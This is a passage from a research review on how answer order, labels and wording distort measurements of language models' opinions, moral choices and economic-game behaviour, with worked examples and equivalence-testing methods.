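When a model has no question to answer, the order of the options can strongly affect which one it picks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the four answer options from legal test questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 7.7%, where an unbiased guesser would pick each 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last.

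Surveys and economic games fall between these extremes, since their questions are real but have no correct answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose among five courses of action in international crises. It picked the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with an expected 20%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference in a sample this large, but an A-bias of 0.02 would rarely change a conclusion.

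*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how models change their answers under pressure from a user, also found mostly small order effects. In its screening questions, 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the order reversed. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the first option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view freely and the last option by 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. A correction based on the bias measured in one format may therefore increase the bias in another.

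Small open models still show systematic order effects. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found them in every model it tested on 134 four-option opinion questions, though they were modest for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

According to *GYROval*, neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. It cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose a single slot up to 92% of the time. They could remove the effect only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. *GYROval* describes such averaging as the only workable remedy for models available only through an interface that returns text. A two-option game has only two orders, so averaging over them takes little extra work.

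Current chat-tuned models may not give near-uniform answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave open models a six-question personality scale with five answer options. Without a description of a person to answer as, the models chose the midpoint 60% of the time and never chose the second or fourth option. The entropy of their answers averaged 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people and a maximum of 2.32. Giving the models information about a person improved the results, and raising the temperature never brought a comparable improvement.

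The two results are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different methods and models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters and got their most uniform answers from base models, while the later study sampled answers from chat-tuned models. The difference still matters for correcting the bias. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the midpoint in place, so averaging over the scale's two natural orders cannot remove a preference for the middle.

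### Errors that change direction from topic to topic

Even after a researcher has dealt with order and labels, a model's answers may still differ from people's. Critics usually suspect that the answers reflect the views of some social group, such as educated liberals, whose writing or ratings shaped the model's training. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) argue that the critics' distrust is justified but that this explanation is wrong.

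*Machine Bias* used opinion-poll questionnaires to compare three accounts of how models answer survey questions. The first, "representativity", is that models reproduce the opinions of the population. The second, "social bias", is that they consistently reproduce those of particular groups. The results fitted the third, "machine bias". The models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, and the bias changed unpredictably from one topic to the next. The preprint describes the answers to each question as covering only a small region of social space, and a different region every time. The answers to one question might resemble those of retired farmers, for example, and the answers to the next those of urban students.

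"Random" here refers to differences between topics. On any one topic the model repeats much the same answer.

The distinction determines what a researcher can correct. Take four invented questions and two invented models:

| Question | People who agree | Model with a social bias | Model with machine bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% | 15% |
| 3 | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 30% | 45% | 10% |

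Suppose a researcher has human answers to the first three questions and wants to correct a model's answer to the fourth. The socially biased model overstates agreement by 10 points on average, so subtracting 10 from its last answer gives 35% and reduces the error from 15 points to 5. The other model overstates agreement by about 8 points on average, but subtracting 8 from its last answer gives 2% and increases the error from 20 points to 28. Reweighting the simulated respondents by education or party would not help either, since no single group is consistently over-represented. Any statistical correction would need human answers to the question being corrected.

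In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) put 15 World Values Survey questions on economic views and wellbeing to six models, which answered as people of various ages, classes and education levels in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. Of the 90 average answers, 94.4% differed significantly from the human average. With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so this percentage alone doesn't show how large the errors were.

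In their second, more telling comparison, they drew small samples of real respondents and checked how often the sample's average came closer to the population's than the synthetic average did. A single person came closer 47.5% of the time, two people 60.8%, and 128 people 97.6%. On these questions, the synthetic average was about as accurate as the answer of one randomly chosen person. This supports the claim that the errors are large, though it does not test whether their direction is unpredictable.

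There is also evidence that models' answers lean consistently towards some social groups. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared ten commercial models with the European Social Survey and found that they matched some groups' values better than others', especially when groups were divided by education, income, occupation and religion. Both findings can be true, because a model might make large errors that vary by topic and still lean slightly towards one group on average over hundreds of questions. Anyone claiming such a lean also has to pass Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' test, by showing that the favoured group is not simply the one whose answers are spread most evenly across the options.

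### Answers pulled towards the middle

A synthetic sample can get the averages roughly right and still mislead. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which synthetic poll answers reproduced some overall features of real ones but differed in how much they varied and in how opinions related to people's characteristics.

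*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) is the most detailed check on recent models. The researchers used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance. They gave 37 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the profiles of 100 of these employees and had each model fill in the questionnaire as each employee.

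The models chose the ends of the scales less often than people did, by 22 percentage points, and the midpoint more often, by 17 points. Their answers also varied less within a questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points for a synthetic employee and 1.19 for a real one. They did this even though the prompt told them to use the full range. In pilot runs without a warning against socially desirable answers, several models had defaulted to the midpoint.

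Low variation in a model's answers can lead researchers to plan studies that are too small. On the job-performance questions, the standard deviation of the typical model's answers was 0.55 times that of people's answers. The sample needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who relied on the model would recruit only about 30% of the people required.

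In a dictator game, a bias towards the middle option would look like fairness, because the midpoint of a list from €0 to €10 is also the even split. A researcher could tell the two apart by listing only gifts from €0 to €8. A model that favours fairness should still give €5, while one that favours the middle of the list should move to €4.

A tendency to agree turned out to be a smaller problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured it with pairs of oppositely worded statements, some in favour of change and some against it. Someone with consistent views agrees with one kind and disagrees with the other, so the two average out, whereas someone who agrees with everything gets a high score. The models scored 0.24 human standard deviations above people on average. Individual models ranged from 0.54 below, for Claude Sonnet 5, to 1.26 above, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so the average is a poor guide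 to any one of them. (A habit of answering "yes" or "no" whatever the question is a separate matter, and one that can be strong even in current models.)

The hardest test was whether synthetic answers could predict real employees' self-rated performance. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts this rating from an employee's attitudes and engagement, once on real answers and once on each model's answers. They then applied each regression to real employees whose data they had held back. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

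The regression fitted on real answers had an $R^2$ of 0.28. Those fitted on synthetic answers averaged −0.14, and 20 of the 37 were below zero. Answers from four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, did as well as the human data. The models' answers were about half a scale point too low overall, which also lowers $R^2$, so a negative value does not prove that a model has the relationships backwards. But some relationships were wrong too. The researchers checked seven chains of influence between variables that had no significant effect in the human data, and four of them were significant in the pooled synthetic data.

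Checking a model's answers one question at a time would miss errors in how the answers relate to each other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that matches public support for each of two policies but fails to reproduce the tendency of supporters of one to oppose the other.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also combined several properties of the answers into a similarity score from 0 to 1. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A statistical generator fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82. The generator had some advantage because it was fitted to real answers to the same questionnaire, while the models were given none. But showing the models examples of real answers did not close the gap. MiniMax-M3 also scored −0.24 on the prediction test, so a high similarity score does not guarantee useful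 data.

Averaging all the models' answers for each employee did not help either. The result scored 0.56, lower than any individual model. Averaging removed differences between employees but probably kept the errors the models shared.

This was one questionnaire in one small country, and models have done somewhat better on other surveys. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had four models answer a 2024 European Union survey about artificial intelligence and work, again using the profiles of real respondents. On general attitudes to the technology, several models reproduced much of the ordering of age and education groups, and some reproduced part of the variation between countries. They did both less reliably on questions about specific uses at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individual respondents. Other models sometimes came closer to the spread of human answers, but a model could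 do so and still get the average badly wrong.

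## Moral dilemmas: telling a preference from a habit of answering no

A moral dilemma in an experiment usually ends with a yes-or-no question. A model that tends to give one answer for reasons unrelated to the story can therefore seem to hold a moral view. Psychologists reported this bias in 2025, and later experiments have shown that its cause differs from model to model.

### The 2025 comparison with people

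Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to several language models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models either advised someone facing the dilemma or answered as a participant would.

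Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, were collective-action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

The other 13 were moral dilemmas in which the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Cheung and colleagues called this a stronger omission bias than people's. Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or lesser harm from action.

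In a second study, with 474 new participants and a preregistered analysis plan, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The omission bias appeared again, and the researchers also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" People's answers changed much less with the wording, and they showed no general tendency to answer "no".

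The third study, also registered in advance, had 491 participants and used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models showed both biases again. (A fourth study looked for their origin in the models' training.)

GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards "no", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The results in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* fit that. When asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, it never answered "yes" and answered "no" 89% of the time. "Yes" meant acting in both cases, so the scenario clearly affected its answers.

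### Why one wording cannot identify the cause

When a question ends with "Answer yes or no", a model might answer "no" because it thinks the proposed action is wrong. It might also answer "no" because it tends to reject whatever a question proposes, to choose the word "no", or to choose the last option listed.

In an invented dilemma, a nurse can break a hospital rule to save a patient. A researcher asks a model both whether the nurse should break the rule and whether she should refrain, with "yes" and "no" listed in both orders. The table gives the share of "no" answers.

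| Question | "No" printed last | "No" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Should she act? | 80% | 60% |
| Should she refrain? | 70% | 50% |

The answer "no" averages 65% across the four cells, so the lean toward "no", regardless of its meaning or position, is 15 percentage points above an even split. "No" averages 75% when it comes last and 55% when it comes first, so position adds or subtracts 10 points. It averages 70% when it means doing nothing and 60% when it means acting, so the lean toward inaction adds or subtracts only 5 points. In the first cell, "no" comes last and means doing nothing, so all three effects raise its share: 50 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 80.

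A researcher who asked only the standard question would see 80% against acting and report a strong preference for inaction, but the balanced figure is 55%.

The four versions don't show whether the 15 points come from the word "no" or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. The researcher can test this by having the model answer "A" for yes and "B" for no in half of the prompts, and swapping the letters in the other half. If the average share of rejections falls back to 50%, the word caused the bias. If it stays at 65%, the model tends to reject what is proposed.

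### Crossing the question, the order and the labels

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, ran this design on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Varying the amount of reasoning gave 23 configurations, which answered 1,353,104 prompts in total. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas used Cheung and colleagues' story texts word for word. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet because several models refused to answer them.

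Huang first measured each model's moral view without relying on "yes" or "no" answers. The models rated how acceptable each action and its alternative were, on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Huang ran the scales in both directions and worded the question in three ways. The resulting *stance*, θ, runs from −1 (follow the rule) to +1 (take the action with the greater overall benefit). A model that rates the action 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4 has a stance of +0.3.

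The ratings were fairly consistent. For a given dilemma, a model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the question, while its stances on different dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units. In the typical configuration, only about 10% of the variation between versions came from random differences between repeats, which is another reason to add more wordings instead of more repeats.

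Huang asked each yes-or-no question in two versions that differed only in the verb, "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the action. Huang tested both verbs with each printed order of the answers and, in a further set of prompts, with neutral labels such as A and B.

The wording had its largest effect on dilemmas where a model's stance was close to neutral. Huang describes this with a standard logistic curve:

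$$P(\text{action}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The offset $m$ measures how far the format shifts the answer, in the same units as the stance, and $s$ measures how gradually the model's answer changes with its stance. The term for the pull of the word has a plus sign when "yes" supports the action and a minus sign when "no" does.

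Suppose $m$ is −0.2 and $s$ is 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is exactly neutral, it supports the action 27% of the time if "yes" means support and 73% of the time if "no" does. On a dilemma where its stance is +0.8, it supports the action 95% and 99% of the time, respectively. The same model therefore looks much less stable on hard dilemmas than on easy ones.

The next table gives the fitted offsets. Negative numbers indicate a bias towards the word "no" or towards the last option. "With reasoning" means the highest reasoning setting Huang tested.

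| Model | Word, no reasoning | Word, with reasoning | Position, no reasoning | Position, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.88 | −0.12 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.05 | – | −0.02 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
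| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.03 | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | −0.02 | – | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | −0.06 | – | +0.02 |

The large pulls are all in Claude models, though Sonnet 5 has almost none. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the fit reliably shows only the direction of the word effect, not its exact size. Where position mattered most, the models favoured the last option, whereas people tend to favour the first in written lists.

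Reasoning reduced the largest pulls but did not remove every bias. In Sonnet 4.6, the position effect almost disappeared but the word effect remained. GPT-5.4 mini had no measurable pull without reasoning but had one towards "yes" with it. A researcher also has to check that the model actually reasoned. The table has no "with reasoning" figures for Sonnet 5 because, at the low-effort setting Huang tried, it produced no reasoning on 99% of calls.

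A model with a small average offset may still have a habit of answering "no". GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to neutral on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so the format could easily have affected its answers, but it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral on only three. Its average offset was near zero mainly because it had clear preferences on the other 15, and the fit suggests that it would lean towards "no" on harder cases.

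### Surface effects and one possible exception

When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels, the Claude models' bias towards "no" fell sharply. The bias had come from the word itself, so these models had no general tendency to reject what they were asked about. Some models then favoured one of the new labels, which is also a format effect.

The first version of the study, from July 2026, concluded that no leading model favored "yes" or "no" in itself. The revised version tested more models and found an exception. With neutral labels and no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers depended on which label stood for "yes" and which for "no". The effect was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.30 for the 15-point pull in the nurse example. It appeared with all five sets of labels and fell to 0.22 with the most reasoning.

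An ordinary yes-or-no test would have missed this. When Huang reversed the question with "yes" and "no" as the answers, Luna's pull was only 0.08, because opposing influences can cancel out.

Huang then checked whether the exception depended on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". In a further experiment, Huang changed the whole question, as in Cheung and colleagues' materials, so that "yes" supported different courses of action in the two versions. Luna's verdict effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and none of the estimates was clearly different from zero. The effect therefore seems to come more from one way of reversing a question than from the model's moral outlook.

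Dropping the labels altogether is a simpler way to avoid these problems. Huang asked 21 of the configurations to state in their own words what they would do, and had two other language models classify each reply. Both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and whenever both found one, they agreed on which it was. In the typical configuration, these choices correlated at 0.87 with the graded ratings and at about the same level with the balanced yes-or-no answers.

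One unusual moral view also stayed the same when the format changed. In a dilemma based on Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's stance on the sacrificial action was +0.99, while the leading models averaged −0.67. It chose the same side when it answered freely and defended the choice by its consequences. This is good evidence of a preference, at least on that kind of dilemma.

Huang did not test the models from the 2025 study, so the experiment cannot show what caused their lean towards "no", but it does show that such a lean can arise without any tendency to reject. In the July version, Huang also put Cheung and colleagues' exact questions to a Claude Sonnet model. The pull towards "no" was 0.12, and after balancing the order of the answers it was indistinguishable from zero, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The 2025 finding that models change their answers with the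 wording far more than people do still stands, but it is less certain that this reflects a bias towards saying no.

### Labels that look like moral values

The same problem affects dilemmas that aren't answered with "yes" or "no". In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto later gave language models similar choices and reported that they mostly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

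Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, and got almost the same results as Takemoto. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios, nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the letters, it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. This bias toward "(B)" is the opposite of the A-bias found in surveys.

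If the scenarios are balanced, a model that always picks the same label should show no preferences. These scenarios were not balanced, so a model could get a detailed moral profile just by favouring a label. Choosing "Case 1" meant sparing the larger group in about 75% of the scenarios where group size differed. It also meant sparing men over women, and pets over humans, in about 75% of the scenarios that made those comparisons.

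After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt, changing labels, order, punctuation and small details of wording. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the scenarios. The other three did so for between 0% and 1.3%.

Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models cannot reason about such dilemmas seems too strong for the largest model. They also looked at scenarios that differed in just one respect and counted how often the answers disagreed across three versions of the prompt. Random guessing would produce disagreement 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers disagreed 70% of the time when the choice was between men and women, but only 16% when it was between humans and pets and 22% when it was between more and fewer lives. The model seems to have had a few real preferences, with its other answers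 determined by the labels, as one would expect from Huang's curve.

Some of the changes also made the questions harder for the models. One version printed "(B)" before "(A)", an order models rarely encounter. In this format, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 98% to 79%, even when one option killed people and the other spared them. It is better to keep the labels in their usual order and swap the options they refer to.

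### Omission bias needs a different test

Reversing a question controls for a model's habit of answering "no", but it cannot show whether the model prefers inaction or prefers one outcome. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to change what happens if nobody acts.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of scenarios to tell a preference from a habit of answering "no". In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he will do it only if asked, and the model must say whether it will ask him. In the second, he will do it unless stopped, and the model must say whether it will stop him. If the model answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second, so the model cannot be following a preference about the deer. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" both times as omission bias.

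But a model that always says "no" would get the same score. Two more questions separate the explanations:

| If the agent does nothing | Question | Always answers "no" | Always prefers inaction | Always wants the deer put down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer suffers | Will you have your friend do it? | no | no | yes |
| Deer suffers | Will you refrain from asking him? | no | yes | no |
| Deer dies | Will you stop him? | no | no | no |
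| Deer dies | Will you let him go on? | no | yes | yes |

Lee and colleagues ask only the first and third questions, on which a habit of answering "no" and a preference for inaction produce the same answers. Their rates are therefore best read as an upper limit on how often omission bias explains why these models answer "no" to both.

The rates of answering "no" twice range from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, with GPT-4o mini at 45%. A model that guessed would answer "no" twice 25% of the time, but it would answer "yes" twice just as often. Gemma answered "yes" twice in only 1% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 23%, more often than it answered "no" twice. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate of double "no" answers. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion.

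These figures come from unusually difficult cases. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the scenarios on which the simulated philosophers firmly disagreed. The eight tested models averaged 30% on these scenarios and about 12% on a sample of the excluded ones. There is no human baseline for the new scenarios, so the rates do not show whether the models have more omission bias than people.

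Cheung and colleagues used far fewer dilemmas, but they compared models with people and varied both what "yes" meant and what happened if nobody acted. Averaging over both should cancel out a constant tendency to answer "no", so that tendency alone is unlikely to explain the omission bias in their second study. The finding remains the best evidence that the chat models of 2024 favoured inaction more than people did. Huang's results do not settle whether current models still do, because the stance scale compares rules with consequences, and following the rule requires action in some dilemmas.

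The finding that models are more altruistic than people has had less scrutiny. A bias towards "no" could have contributed to it only where "no" was the generous answer, because where "yes" was generous, the bias would have made the models look more selfish. Asking both "Will you donate the money?" and "Will you keep the money?" would show whether it did. Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games also suggest that models are more altruistic, though the human players often had real money at stake and the models did not. In Cheung and colleagues' study, both the people and the models only said what they would do.

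## Comparing average choices with human averages

After dealing with format effects, a researcher can ask whether a model's average choice matches the human average. Many studies run a significance test and treat "no significant difference" as a match. But this test can only provide evidence that two averages differ, and it often misses a real difference when the data are few or noisy.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard play a one-round trust game in late 2023 and early 2024. None of the three differed significantly from human players in the share of points sent, which was about half for humans. The researchers concluded that the chatbots emulated the way people place trust. But Claude sent significantly more than the other two, by 8–12%, so the three could not all have had exactly the human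 average. The researchers suggest that the comparison with people found no significant difference because human choices varied twice as much as each chatbot's and the human sample was smaller. The 492 human choices came from only 82 people.

### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model and people differ by more than some margin, and asks whether the data rule this out. The researcher sets the margin ε in advance, as the largest difference that would not matter for the study's purpose. If $d$ is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the model passes when

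$$d - t\,\mathrm{SE} \ge -\varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad d + t\,\mathrm{SE} \le \varepsilon$$

The first condition rules out a model average that is too far below the human average, and the second rules out one that is too far above it. With each test at the 5% level, $t$ is about 1.65 in large samples and 2.02 with six observations. Together, the conditions require the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin.

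Bin Tareaf applied this test to ultimatum offers, using a human average of 40% and a margin of 5 percentage points. Each model played six runs of 50 games. Qwen2.5-14B's average offer was 40%, with almost no variation between runs, so it passed. Qwen3-32B offered 49% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The standard error of that average is 1/√6, or about 0.4 points, which puts the difference from the human average between 8.2 and 9.8 points. The model failed because this is more than the 5-point margin.

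Two invented models show the other possible outcomes:

| Model | Average offer | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | about 0 | no | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | +8.2 to +9.8 | yes | no |
| Invented, precise | 42% | +1 to +3 | yes | yes |
| Invented, noisy | 43% | −4 to +10 | no | no |

The model with the precise estimate differs from people, but by too little to matter. The model with the noisy estimate is riskier to interpret, because anyone relying on a significance test alone would judge it human-like when the true gap could be 10 points. The study needs more data to determine whether that model is close to the human average.

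Whether a model passes also depends on the margin. Qwen3-32B would have passed with the 10-point margin that Bin Tareaf used for public goods contributions, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reported a pass or a failure. Bin Tareaf posted the margins publicly about three hours before the first run.

This version of the test uses one exact number for the human average, although the average varies between populations. If the baseline were the 51% average offer from the Japanese study, Qwen3-32B's 49% would pass and Qwen2.5-14B's 40% would fail. Most of the baselines here come from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that doesn't match them may still resemble people elsewhere.

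### Twelve models against the human baselines

The ultimatum game is part of SILICA, a set of five games that Bin Tareaf built to compare groups of language models with published human results. The August 2026 study covers 9,115 runs of twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on one consumer graphics card. Copies of the same model played each other, and the repeated games usually had 30 runs of ten rounds.

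The table shows average choices under the standard prompt.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: first round | Public goods: last round | Ultimatum: offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human baseline* | *20–50%* | *50%* | *15%* | *40%* |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
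| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | 83% | 53% | 79% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54% | 78% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% | 47% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73% | – | – | 20% |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data passed the equivalence test for first-round public goods contributions, but none passed for last-round contributions. Only Qwen2.5-14B passed for ultimatum offers, and no model passed for dictator giving. For the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf checked only whether a model's average cooperation rate was between 20% and 50%. All twelve models fell outside this wide range, with ten cooperating more than 50% of the time and two hardly at all.

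The eight passes are only limited evidence that the models choose as people do, because people happen to contribute half on average in the first round, and a program that always chose half would also pass. The same program would fail on ultimatum offers, where the seven models that offered between 47% and 51% also failed.

The last round is a harder test, because matching the human average there requires contributions to fall as the game goes on. Seven of the eleven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three contributed exactly the same. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, from 15% to nothing. The simple conditional-cooperator program described earlier reproduced the human decline. Another simple program, which favours actions that have worked well before, cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, inside the human range. Since such simple programs can produce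 these results, the models' failures probably don't come from a lack of reasoning ability.

In some runs, players could also punish each other after each round, spending 1 point to remove 3 from another player. This option raises contributions in human groups. Among the nine models with enough data, it lowered last-round contributions in four, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest decreases, while the two that never punished anyone showed no change. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, which left little room for an increase, but that can't explain the decreases. The human benchmark is a single experiment, so it is safer to compare the direction of the effect than its size.

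In SILICA, the models matched people most closely in a game where 24 players have to settle on a shared name. Human groups always do, and ten of the twelve models did in most runs.

### How much depends on the wording

Bin Tareaf repeated the games, changing one thing in the prompt each time. Some changes affected only the prompt's form, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order, presenting a persona as a table or giving the players names instead of letters. Others affected its content, such as making the persona selfish, describing the actions in moral terms or telling the model to reason first.

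Changes in form significantly shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes in content did so in 56 of 111. It is reasonable for a model to respond to content. For example, a selfish persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, which roughly matches the instruction in the prompt.

As in the trust game, the lack of a significant difference in the other 63 comparisons does not show that form made no difference. Each altered version had only about ten runs, and the correction for multiple tests made each test stricter. However, the 71 comparisons exclude cases where every run gave the same result under both prompts, so they overstate how often form matters.

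A few of the format effects were as large as the gaps between models and people. Swapping the order of the two listed actions lowered Llama 3.1's cooperation by 40 points, in addition to the 58-point drop for Qwen3-14B described earlier. The prisoner's dilemma figures in the table come from only one order of the actions. Qwen3-14B's adjusted cooperation rate of 56% is just above the human range, so most of its apparent excess is a format effect. Researchers should therefore run the equivalence test on the adjusted response.

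The answer format can also affect a model's average choices. When Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced open questions with lists of 21 options in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, 11 of 20 average choices changed significantly. Some of these changes were unavoidable because the list didn't include the model's original answer. With an open question, GPT-4o always gave $1 as the smallest ultimatum offer it would accept out of $100, but the list went up in steps of $5.

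### Which differences recur

The same study compared four models with people on five decisions from four games, using human data that Mei and colleagues had collected. In one of the games, which measures risk-taking, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if any opened box contains a bomb. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per model for each decision. The table shows where the models differed significantly from people when answering open questions.

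| Decision | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: amount given | more | more | more | – |
| Ultimatum: amount offered | – | – | more | – |
| Ultimatum: smallest offer accepted | lower | – | lower | lower |
| Public goods: contribution | – | more | less | – |
| Boxes opened | fewer | more | more | fewer |

A dash does not show that a model matched humans, because Wang and colleagues tested only for differences, not for equivalence. Three of the seven dashes are for Llama, whose answers varied the most, with an average standard deviation of about 22% of the scale. With that much variation, 100 answers give a 90% interval of about 3.6 points either side of the average. Llama could therefore pass a 5-point equivalence test only if its average were within 1.4 points of the human average.

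The most common pattern across models is choosing half. GPT-4o consistently gave $50 of $100 as a dictator, DeepSeek-V3 consistently contributed half its endowment to the public good, and most of the models in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games centred on an even split. DeepSeek-V3 also opened 50 of the 100 boxes, but this is weaker evidence of the pattern because opening 50 maximizes expected earnings.

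A model that always chose half would seem to have a different bias in each game. Compared with the human baselines, it would give 22 percentage points more as a dictator, offer 10 points more in the ultimatum game, and contribute the same amount in the first public goods round but 35 points more in the last. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Three of the four models Wang and colleagues tested gave more than people did in the dictator game, but only one offered significantly more in the ultimatum game. A researcher who finds a model generous in one game should check whether the generosity disappears in a game where people also choose half.

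The habit persists in newer models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercial models in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, everyone loses their remaining money with a known probability. An equal share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly 2 in every round in 99.7% of cases, and it still did so when the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split.

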